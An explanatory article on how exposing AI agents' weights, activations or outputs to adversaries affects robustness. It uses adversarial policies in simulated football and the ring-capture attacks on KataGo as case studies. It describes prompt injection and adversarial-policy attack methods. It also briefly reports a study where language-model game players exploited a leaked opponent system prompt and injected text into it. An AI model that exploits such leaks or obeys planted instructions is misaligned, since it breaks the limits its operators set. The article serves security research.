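# Exposing the Internal State of AI Agents to Adversaries: Effects on Robustness

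## What can be exposed, to whom, and why it might matter

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information and chooses actions toward a goal. It may control a player in a simulated football match, or read and answer someone's e-mail. Most current agents run on neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numbers a training process adjusts until the outputs are right. People who want an agent to fail differ greatly in how much of it they can see. The public usually sees only what the agent says or does. The engineers who built it can read every number inside it, and so can anyone with a computer if the company has published those numbers.

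Computer security experts have argued for decades about how much this difference matters, and AI has reopened the argument. Inside information makes weaknesses easier to find, which helps both attackers and the people trying to find and fix those weaknesses.

### What can be exposed

The weights of a neural network are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model computes. The model combines each input with its weights to produce activations, the intermediate numbers in that computation. A gradient lists how much, and in which direction, a chosen quantity would change with a small change to each input value or weight. Developers use gradients to train a model, and an attacker can use them to find the input change that does the most damage. Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations and gradients for any input, but someone who sees the activations for a few inputs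 still does not know the weights.

Security researchers distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute its activations and gradients. Gray-box access provides partial inside information, such as output probabilities or a copy of the model that the attacker can query freely.

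| Item | What it is | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions | What any user sees | Black-box |
| Reasoning trace | The text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers | Black-box if every user sees it, gray-box if the maker normally hides it |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model rates each possible answer | Gray-box |
| Training losses | Scores of how wrong the model was on its training examples | Gray-box |
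| Source code | The program that runs the model and connects it to tools | Gray-box without the weights |
| Activations, gradients, weights | The model's internals | White-box |
| Design of the defence | Which filters and monitors protect the model, and how they work | Possible at any level |

The last row fits the scale badly, because an attacker can know exactly how a safety filter works without having seen any weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model and information about it separately.

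Usage also varies, especially for the middle level. Charnock and colleagues classify access to some activations as gray-box and access to raw reasoning traces as black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a gray-box investigator is typically a business that rents a model, and so has the logs, prompts and records of tool use but no internals. A reader can therefore infer little from the label alone about what an attacker saw. The levels are also not fully separate. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider who analyses output probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its hidden layers.

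### Three kinds of adversary

A malicious outsider wants the system to do harm or serve the wrong person, and normally starts with black-box access, which is often enough. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. The attacker does not need to see the agent's internals to do this. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on the security of language-model agents and found that 66% dealt with weaknesses in what the agent takes in, including prompt injection. Some outsiders are former insiders, such as the former contractor in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), who knows a model's architecture and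 the public data behind it but has no direct access to the current weights.

A paid tester attacks the agent with its owner's permission and reports which attacks work. Testers may get deeper access than the public, but this carries some risk that their findings leak.

The third kind of adversary is another agent with its own aims. It may be an opponent in a game or a robot on the same warehouse floor, and it need not intend harm, only have a goal that conflicts with the first agent's. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on large AI models, lists false information from other robots as a separate entry point and describes trust between agents as comparatively little studied. Unlike a human hacker, an artificial opponent can read and react to the victim's internal numbers in the middle of a game, and it can practise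 against the same victim for millions of rounds. Sometimes the victim's owner grants this access on purpose, because agents that work together have to share some information.

### Robustness, and two questions about it

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended against an attacker with stated knowledge, powers and budget. All three have to be stated because, for example, an image classifier may withstand random specks on a photograph but fail when an attacker uses its gradients to choose the specks. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim. A low rate may reflect a strong system or a weak attack. The most informative test is usually an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

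Security engineers write these assumptions down as a threat model. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, stress that a good threat model also identifies the threats a system does not withstand, and they find that AI research covers these less thoroughly. In their view, neither AI nor security has a general certificate of "secure enough".

With robustness defined this way, access raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether an attacker who sees more of a fixed system succeeds more often. The second is whether a system that can change ends up more or less robust a year later if attackers, testers or the public can see inside it. The answers can differ. A company that publishes its model may suffer more successful attacks this month but have a more robust model next year because outsiders found the faults.

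*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) illustrates the role of time with a leaf-covered pit on a garden path. The pit catches the first trespasser but not the second, who has heard about it. The defender can dig new pits between visits, and the trespasser can prod the ground with a stick, after which the defender needs a cover that withstands the stick but gives way under a person. Hiding the trap helps most when attacks are rare and attackers cannot share what they learn. Conditions are the opposite for a popular AI model, because millions of people may be using identical copies, and a trick that works on one copy will generally work on the rest until the maker changes something.

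### A worked example

A model small enough to check by hand shows what secrecy does for a fixed system. It takes in four numbers and computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, −2, 1, 4),

which is to say 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 4x₄ + b. It accepts the input if the score is above zero and otherwise rejects it. Let b be −5.5. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) then scores 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, and the model accepts it. An attacker wants a rejection, and may move each of the four numbers by at most 0.1.

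If the attacker knows w, the best attack follows at once: lower the first, third and fourth numbers by 0.1, and raise the second, whose weight is negative. The score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) = 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model rejects the input. This takes no queries at all. (In a linear model the gradient of the score with respect to the input is simply w, so a view of the gradient would serve just as well.)

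An attacker who sees only scores first needs five queries to recover b and the weights. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) returns b, here −5.5. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) returns −2.5, and the difference of 3 is the first weight. Three more queries of the same kind give the other weights, and this attacker then knows the same parameters as the one who stole the file.

Suppose now that the model returns only "accept" or "reject". The attacker can start from (1, 1, 1, 1), change one number at a time, and search for the point where the answer flips. The answer flips when the first number falls by about 0.167 or the fourth by 0.125, and a larger weight means a smaller change is enough. For each number, one query shows which way to move, and ten more, each halving the remaining interval, locate the flip to within about 0.001. The four numbers together take 44 queries instead of five, and the results reveal only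 the ratios between the weights, because doubling w and b together would not change any decision. The attack itself needs fewer queries, because it uses only the signs of the weights, and in this tiny case the four queries about direction already reveal those.

An attacker with no information and one try would have to guess which way to move each number. Three of the sixteen combinations produce a rejection.

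Keeping the weights secret means that an attacker has to query the model to copy it, which can take many queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so even a linear model with visible scores would take 150,529 queries to copy in this way, and a company could notice that or forbid it. Real networks are not linear, so the copying is also less exact. But secrecy does not reduce the weakness itself. A shift of 1.0 would still push an input that scores 0.5 below zero, whether or not anyone knows it. To remove the weakness, the maker has to change the weights so that inputs the model should accept score further above zero relative to the shift an attacker can cause. (Shrinking all the weights together would not help, since the scores would shrink too.) Making that change requires the maker to run the same calculation as the attacker.

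### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic statement on what a defender may rely on keeping secret is Kerckhoffs's principle, which is that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a small, replaceable key. It combines and generalises two of the six requirements that Kerckhoffs set out in *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883) for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second requirement is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

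Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. By "secret" he meant the material part of a system (its code books, tables and devices), not the key. The French army of his day used a code dictionary. If many officers carried copies, the enemy could capture one in any skirmish, so in practice only commanders-in-chief could correspond in cipher. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. He also thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer of the mistakes that reveal keys.

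Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who quote the principle often forget the part about replacing the key. That part is hard to apply to AI. A company can keep its model's weights secret, but they make a poor key because they are enormous and the company cannot issue new ones after a leak, the way an army can issue a new keyword. Defences that draw fresh random numbers for each input come closer to having a real key. Ed Felten gave another reason to prefer secret keys to secret designs in a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. He pointed out that we can calculate the odds that an enemy will guess a random key, but not the odds that they will guess a design.

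### The dispute over security by obscurity

Programmers later shortened the principle to a slogan, "no security through obscurity". The CERIAS post is by someone who helped spread the slogan from 1990 on and came to think that people were misusing it. Secrecy makes an attacker do more work, and the extra probing may expose the attacker. On this view, obscurity is a useful layer of defense but should not be the primary protection. Wilkins, in *Obscurity is the only security*, goes further and wants obscurity applied everywhere, but would still give auditors the details so that they spend their time on new weaknesses rather than on layers meant to slow intruders down.

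Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design may make attacks harder if the developer has also built in every good protection. They object to relying on hiding, because it breeds false confidence. They also object to its side effects over the years, as outsiders stop finding faults and owners lose the habit of fixing them.

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models part of this folklore mathematically. Each hacker picks one system to search, and their chance of finding a flaw first is their weighted skill divided by the total weighted skill of everyone searching that system. Searching an open system is free, but searching a closed one has a cost. Suppose that cost is 2, and a hacker would have a 10% chance of winning in the crowded open system and a 50% chance in the less crowded closed one. A hacker who values a find at 3 expects 0.3 from the open system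 and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 from the closed one, so they choose the open one. A hacker who values a find at 20 expects 2 from the open system and 8 from the closed one, so they choose the closed one. Criminals can usually earn more from a flaw than people who report it, so closed systems attract a more malicious group of hackers. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, once nobody can gain by switching systems, the first person to find a flaw is more likely to be malicious in any closed system than in any open one.

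The proof is relevant to the question about time, but two of its assumptions fit AI poorly. It requires that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without spending any money or effort. If everyone must spend even a little, the result no longer follows automatically, although Park and Park expect it to hold in practice. Studying a large model takes hardware and skill even when its weights are free to download. The proof also assumes that a system is safer when a well-meaning person is the first to find a flaw, because that person gets it fixed. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, whereas a flaw in a neural network may be spread over millions of weights. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by Sam Marks that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security because its vulnerabilities are hard to fix. They add that publishing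 the measure a system optimises can lead people to game it and so make the system worse at its job, a problem they think has no good counterpart in security.

Access to internals could therefore strengthen or weaken robustness. An attacker with gradients finds damaging inputs faster, which leaves the defender worse off if the system never changes. But the maker also needs damaging inputs for adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks made against it so that it learns to withstand them. Outside researchers with the same access may also find faults that the maker missed. These benefits arrive only if somebody repairs the system before the attacker has done much with the fault, and no repair reaches copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Hiding the internals slows down both attackers and outside researchers. It can also mislead the defender, since a model that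 has only faced attacks made without access to its internals may look more robust than it is.

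## Football-playing agents whose opponents read their activations

In 2022 four researchers trained agents to play simulated football against opponents that could read the agents' activations throughout the match. Their experiment directly tested whether exposing an agent's internal state makes it easier to beat. The players learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for any observation. An adversarial policy is one trained to make another agent, the target, fail.

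*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) reports that gradient attacks like those in the worked example above also work on agents trained by reinforcement learning. These attacks require the attacker to tamper with what the target observes. An opponent in a game usually can't do that, so an adversarial policy affects what the target sees only through the opponent's movements.

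### An opponent that learned from outside

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that an opponent can attack an agent just by moving around. Their victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps (the small steps in which a simulator advances) by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's weights and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training. Although the runner's weights were public, the blocker had only black-box access to the runner.

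The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, but lay contorted on the ground while the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so the runner could cope with strange opponents in general. To test whether the new blocker's posture was responsible, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This blindfolded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% of games against the new blocker.

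The researchers also recorded the victims' activations, which the adversaries never saw. Adversarial opponents made these activations less typical of normal play than random opponents did. An adversary that could read the activations might therefore find the damaging positions sooner.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues ran the same attack on the retrained runner, they got a new blocker that won at least as often as the first. The new blocker won in a different way, by tripping the runner up, which they took as a sign that repeated rounds of retraining might protect against a range of adversaries.

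### Adding the target's internal state

In *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) kept the target fixed and gave the adversary more information. They used Google Research Football, a simulator in which each agent controls a team of eleven. An agent sees a coarse map of the pitch showing the positions of both teams, the ball and the active player over the last four timesteps, and picks one of 19 actions. It earns 1 point for scoring a goal, loses 1 for conceding, and earns 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the field.

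The researchers first trained 20 targets for 50 million timesteps each. In the first half, each target played against a simple rule-based program and received a bonus for varied play. In the second half, it played against another trained agent and received a penalty for varied play, which made its choices more predictable. The researchers then froze the target's weights.

At each timestep t, both agents see the state of the game, s_t. A white-box adversary also receives a list of numbers m_t from inside the target and chooses its action from the pair (s_t, m_t). Casper and colleagues compared four kinds of adversary:

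| Adversary | What it receives besides the state of the game |
|---|---|
| Black-box control | Nothing |
| Action and value | The target's probability for each of the 19 actions, and its value estimate |
| Latent | The activations of the target's final layer |
| Full | All of the above |

The action probabilities give the adversary a glimpse of what the target is about to do, so that it can prepare a counter.

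The value estimate is the target's forecast of the total reward it will collect from here on, with later rewards counting for less. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the adversary's reward at each step is r_adv = −r_tgt. Its expected total is then

V_adv(s_t) = E[r_adv,t + γ·r_adv,t+1 + γ²·r_adv,t+2 + …] ≈ −V_tgt(s_t),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If the target expects to finish 0.6 points up, the adversary should expect to finish about 0.6 down. This is useful because the training method, proximal policy optimisation, requires the adversary to learn a value estimate of its own. It uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and early in training the estimate is poor. Flipping the sign of the target's number gives it a head start. The number is only approximate, since the target learned it in games against other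 opponents and will tend to be too hopeful against one that has trained to beat it.

The target computes both its action and its value estimate from its final-layer activations. Casper and colleagues included the activations to give the adversary a rich summary of how the target represents the game.

### How much the access helped

Every adversary started from random weights and trained for 50 million timesteps against its target. All three white-box kinds learned faster than the black-box control and were still ahead at the end. The researchers report that each improvement was significant on a one-sided t-test across the 20 targets. The two kinds that saw activations did best, and after 5 million timesteps they scored as many net points per game as the control did after 50 million.

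Exposing a fixed system's activations let an attacker succeed with about a tenth of the playing time, and made the attacker stronger within the amount of training that the researchers tested. Gleave and colleagues needed about eight hours on four processor cores to train one adversary for 20 million timesteps in their simulator, so an attacker with a private copy of a game can often just train for longer. The time saved would matter much more to someone who has to practise against a live service, whose operator might charge for each match or notice millions of them.

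The same paper has two weaker results. In the first, the adversary altered the activations of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, while the model processed a prompt. The adversary's reward depended on the resulting text. Reinforcement learning suits this task because a language model picks its words by sampling, which blocks the usual gradient calculation. Both the white-box adversary and its control could alter activations, but only the white-box one could read them first, so the comparison isolates the effect of reading. Reading made the adversary learn faster, but the control had caught up by 150,000 timesteps. The setting is also very different from an ordinary attack, since a person who can only send prompts can't alter activations.

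The second concerned defence. Casper and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in three ways: alone, against black-box adversaries that disturbed its movements, and against white-box adversaries that did the same but also saw its activations and actions. They trained 50 runners of each type and kept the best 25. Then they removed the adversaries and tested the runners under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. The runners trained against white-box adversaries did better than those trained alone (p = 0.036), but showed no sign of being better than those trained against black-box adversaries. In another version of the paper, which also covers a simulated one-legged hopper, the researchers call the improvement from white-box access modest. Neither version provides much evidence about robustness to attack, because the tests varied physical conditions and included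 no adversaries. The runners might have differed more against a new adversary.

### Foresight, perception or weaknesses?

In the football experiment, the white-box adversaries learned what the target was about to do before choosing their own action in the same timestep. This is close to moving second in a game where both sides are supposed to move at once, so the result does not necessarily show that activations reveal an agent's weaknesses.

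A penalty kick shows how much an opponent can gain by reading a player's action probabilities. Suppose the kicker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper makes a save whenever they guess the side correctly. If the kicker picks each side with probability 0.5, a goalkeeper who can read those probabilities still saves only half the shots. Suppose instead that the kicker favours one side with probability 0.95 each time, and the side depends on a subtle cue in how the ball lies, with half the shots going each way overall. A goalkeeper who reads the probabilities saves 95%, while one who hasn't worked out the cue saves 50%. The football targets were closer to the second kicker, because the researchers had penalised varied play. Exposing the action probabilities of a more random player would probably have harmed it less.

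The goalkeeper without inside information could also catch up by learning the cue. This holds for the football adversaries too. The target's weights never changed and both agents saw the same state, so every number in m_t was something that the black-box adversary could in principle have worked out from what it already saw. Reading the target saved the adversary a great deal of learning but told it nothing that the state of the game did not already determine. (In poker, where the target holds cards its opponent can't see, the target's activations would reveal new facts.)

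Foresight can't explain the whole gain, because the adversaries that saw activations did better than the action-and-value adversary, which already had the target's exact probabilities. The rest of the gain must have come from something else in the final layer. It could have been information about the target's weaknesses, but the activations may instead have spared the adversary some of the work of learning to interpret a map of the pitch. A new adversary has to learn this from scratch, and the target's final layer is a compact description of the map, produced by a network trained for 50 million timesteps. The HalfCheetah result fits this explanation, since that simulator represents the body as a short list of numbers that needs little interpretation, and seeing activations made no visible difference there. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for this to settle the matter.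 A better test would give the adversary the activations of some other well-trained player. If it improved just as much, the gain would come from good perception and have little to do with the target's own weaknesses.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) provides separate evidence on foresight, without access to the victim's internals. The researchers trained an imitator network to predict the victim's next action from its past behaviour, and added the prediction to the adversary's observation. The games were the same kind of robot contests that Gleave and colleagues used. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method that lacks the imitator. Each figure is the share of 1,000 games.

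| Game | Wins without prediction | Wins with prediction | Wins or ties without | Wins or ties with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 68% | 58% | 68% | 58% |
| Sumo Humans | 36% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| Sumo Ants | 2% | 2% | 81% | 81% |

A forecast of the victim's next move doubled the adversary's win rate in one game and seems to have hurt the adversary in another. In Sumo Humans, Bui and colleagues also blanked out the adversary's view of the victim. The adversary with an imitator still won 69% of its games, while the one without won 1%. This gap overstates the effect of the forecast alone, because the imitator still received the victim's state and could pass some of it on. Even so, anticipating the victim's moves may account for much of an adversary's success in some games, and an outsider can learn to do this by watching the victim.

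### Whether such attacks favour the defender

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks, which require access to an agent's internals, help people who are debugging the agent more than people who want to abuse it. Developers and attackers usually both have black-box access, but white-box access is mostly limited to developers.

The argument holds only while the weights stay private. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that some open-source licences require developers who build on the code to publish their own. Since both players see the same state, an attacker with the weights could run a copy of the target during the match and read m_t from the copy, without a live feed from the target. One leak would therefore expose the agent's activations in every later game until its owner retrained it.

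The advantage also depends on what developers do with the failures they find. In the football experiment, Casper and colleagues looked for opponents that beat the targets. In HalfCheetah, they tested whether an adversary with inside access makes a better training partner, and it did no better than one with outside access. Bui and colleagues, however, hardened their targets by retraining them against the adversaries they had found.

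Outsiders have become better at attacking agents without seeing their internals. Casper and colleagues suggested that attackers might learn a model of the victim from black-box access, and several later attacks do this. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees only what a team of agents observes and does. The attacker uses the internals of proxy agents in place of the victims'. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker without access to the target builds a substitute policy that approximates its behaviour. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to the football setting, because the attacker's own actions are its only means of influencing the victim. The attacker sees the victim's observations but none of its internals, and concentrates on the moments when a mistake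 by the victim would do the most harm.

How much these substitutes weaken the case for secrecy as a defence depends on how good they are. *RevengeBench* (2026) has a design that could measure this for agents whose strategies are computer programs. A challenger writes a counter-strategy with no knowledge of its opponent, with a version of the opponent's code reconstructed from its behaviour, or with the real source code. The football experiment had no equivalent of the second condition, so it can't show how much of the tenfold saving an attacker could get from a copy they built themselves.

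Language models can also play games, and their activations may hold more information than their words. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that simple probes, which estimate a quantity from a model's activations, recovered the strategies of the model's opponents significantly better than asking the model did. An opponent with the same probes could find out what the model had worked out about it. Some developers already keep such information separate during training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both attacker and defender, and neither role sees the reasoning that the other writes before its move.

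Language-model players may also look for inside information without being told to. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played Battleship and two other games on a computer where one file leaked the opponent's system prompt, the instructions its operator had given it, and another let them insert text into the opponent's prompt. The experiment measured how often models exploited either file, but not how much they gained. The rate varied widely between models and between games. Telling a model that its opponent was very weak or cutting-edge made almost no difference.

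## Go programs beaten by opponents that could query a copy of their network

The football adversaries read their target's activations during play. Researchers who attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, could run its neural network on any board position and see the output, but did not look at its internal state. KataGo was also a much harder target than a simulated footballer, since it plays far better than any human.

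In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### Searching with the victim's own network

Given a position, KataGo's network returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then uses Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each visit it walks down the tree from the current position, choosing a move at every step, until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. When the visits run out, it usually plays the move it has explored most. At each step of the walk it picks the move c with the highest

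V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)),

where V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions explored beyond that move, p(c) is the network's probability for the move, n(c) is the number of positions explored beyond it, N is the number explored from the present point in the tree, and α sets how adventurous the search is. Let N be 101 and α be 1. A move with an average of 0.5, a probability of 0.2 and 39 positions explored scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 10/40 = 0.55. A move with an average of 0.4, a probability of 0.1 and only three positions explored scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.65, so the next visit goes there.

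When KataGo searches ahead, it assumes that its opponent judges positions as it does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) dropped that assumption for its adversary. Whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it queried KataGo's network and sampled a move from the probabilities the network returned. This let the adversary plan around KataGo's mistakes. An ordinary search would give little value to a trap that any sensible player would avoid, but the adversary's search could rate it highly if KataGo was likely to fall into it.

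Wang and colleagues class this as gray-box access, because the adversary could query the network even on positions that never arose in a game, but did not use its internals. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, even if the program is a commercial one. (KataGo's weights are in fact public, but an adversary that started from them might simply have become another strong Go player.)

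The adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, so it trained first against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. This was possible because KataGo's developers publish the network's whole training history, which is another kind of exposure.

### A weakness for rings

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass and ran the attack again.

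The second adversary found a more serious weakness. The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits per move, and that 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when the researchers gave it 1 billion visits.

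Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a version trained for about half as long was nearly as effective against KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and beats KataGo only by exploiting a particular weakness. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on an online server it ranked at about a beginner's level.

The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, with moves that someone who has played for a few months might find. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

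David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information travels through the network from stone to stone and that the network can't detect when it has gone all the way round a ring. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. When investigating the failure, Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's activations. They compared positions containing a ring with nearly identical ones in which a moved or recoloured stone broke it. A few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently, and later training against the attack changed the same parts. This helps locate the fault but doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

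### Other programs and human players

The attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never queried. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

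Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did much better by studying the adversary's games and then playing without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move as well. The adversary's strategy was simple enough to explain, and a person could adapt it to whatever the opponent did.

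Others have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) adds Golaxy to the list and notes that Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source. Being closed-source did not protect them, because they shared a weakness with a program that anyone could study.

The researchers used access to the network to find the weakness, but exploiting it afterwards did not require access. It is less clear whether they could have found it without access. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before. But they did not train a comparison adversary without access, as the football researchers did, so we can't tell from their experiment how much work the access saved. An outsider could instead train an imitator of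 the program, as Bui and colleagues did for simulated robots. That took tens of millions of timesteps of play, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need more.

The researchers have some evidence that better predictions of the victim help the adversary. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, and in five of those it had held a winning position before making a mistake. When the researchers let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its network, it found the right move in all five positions. In two of them, simulating ten visits was enough.

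### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began training KataGo against the attack, starting 0.08% of its games against itself from positions in which the attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues tested a network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, tested two later networks and tried two defences of their own.

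In one defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the hardened KataGo. In another, they changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which works outwards from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might explain why it loses track of large rings. They trained a new program from scratch on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

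The table shows how each network did against an existing attack and against one trained specifically to beat it. Numbers in brackets are the victim's visits per move.

| Network | Existing attack wins | Freshly trained attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
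| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

All the new attacks in the table captured rings of stones. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, but a person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against the others. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous. The transformer's losses show that convolution isn't the cause of this weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because such positions rarely arise when a program plays only against itself.

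A different kind of attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. But the rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position, so KataGo can't recapture, and a group it had killed comes back to life. After KataGo was trained on positions from this attack, the attack won none of 200 games.

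### What KataGo gained from exposure

Each repair worked against its intended attack, but the win rates show no steady progress against new ones. At 4,096 visits, the freshly trained adversary's win rate fell from 97% before the repairs to 47% in May 2023, then rose to 65% and 75%. New attacks did not require more computation either. The 2023 adversaries each needed about 1,100 days of additional training on one standard graphics processor, and the 2024 adversary needed 293. These comparisons are rough because each adversary built on an earlier one and the training schedules differed. The repairs did make search more useful. Two other new adversaries won 81% and 91% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, but 4% and 5% at 4,096.

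Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 processor-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. Finding an attack takes most of the computation, and outsiders who publish one save the developer that work. Wu received this help because KataGo was open. But each contribution covered only one version of the attack, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers still have the advantage. They think a developer might succeed with a large enough collection of attacks, if someone finds a more efficient way to generate them.

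Hiding a repaired network would protect it only partly. The last adversary from the nine rounds had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, which Wu had repaired separately, but still won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits. But the attack involving the two stones did not transfer at all to the original KataGo or the transformer.

Human players also found some of the newer attacks harder to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the ring attack trained against it. He never managed the two-stone attack at 256 visits or above, probably because it requires finely balanced threats across the whole board. Access to a copy of the network may therefore matter more for using these attacks than it did for the original. But when Pelrine copied the larger rings of the 2024 adversary, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096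 visits on his third try.

### KataGo since 2024

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024. They mention ResTNet, a Go program that combines convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some.

In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than the best humans. The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026) that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin had asked for the handicap because he thinks humans can't beat AI in an even game. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead.

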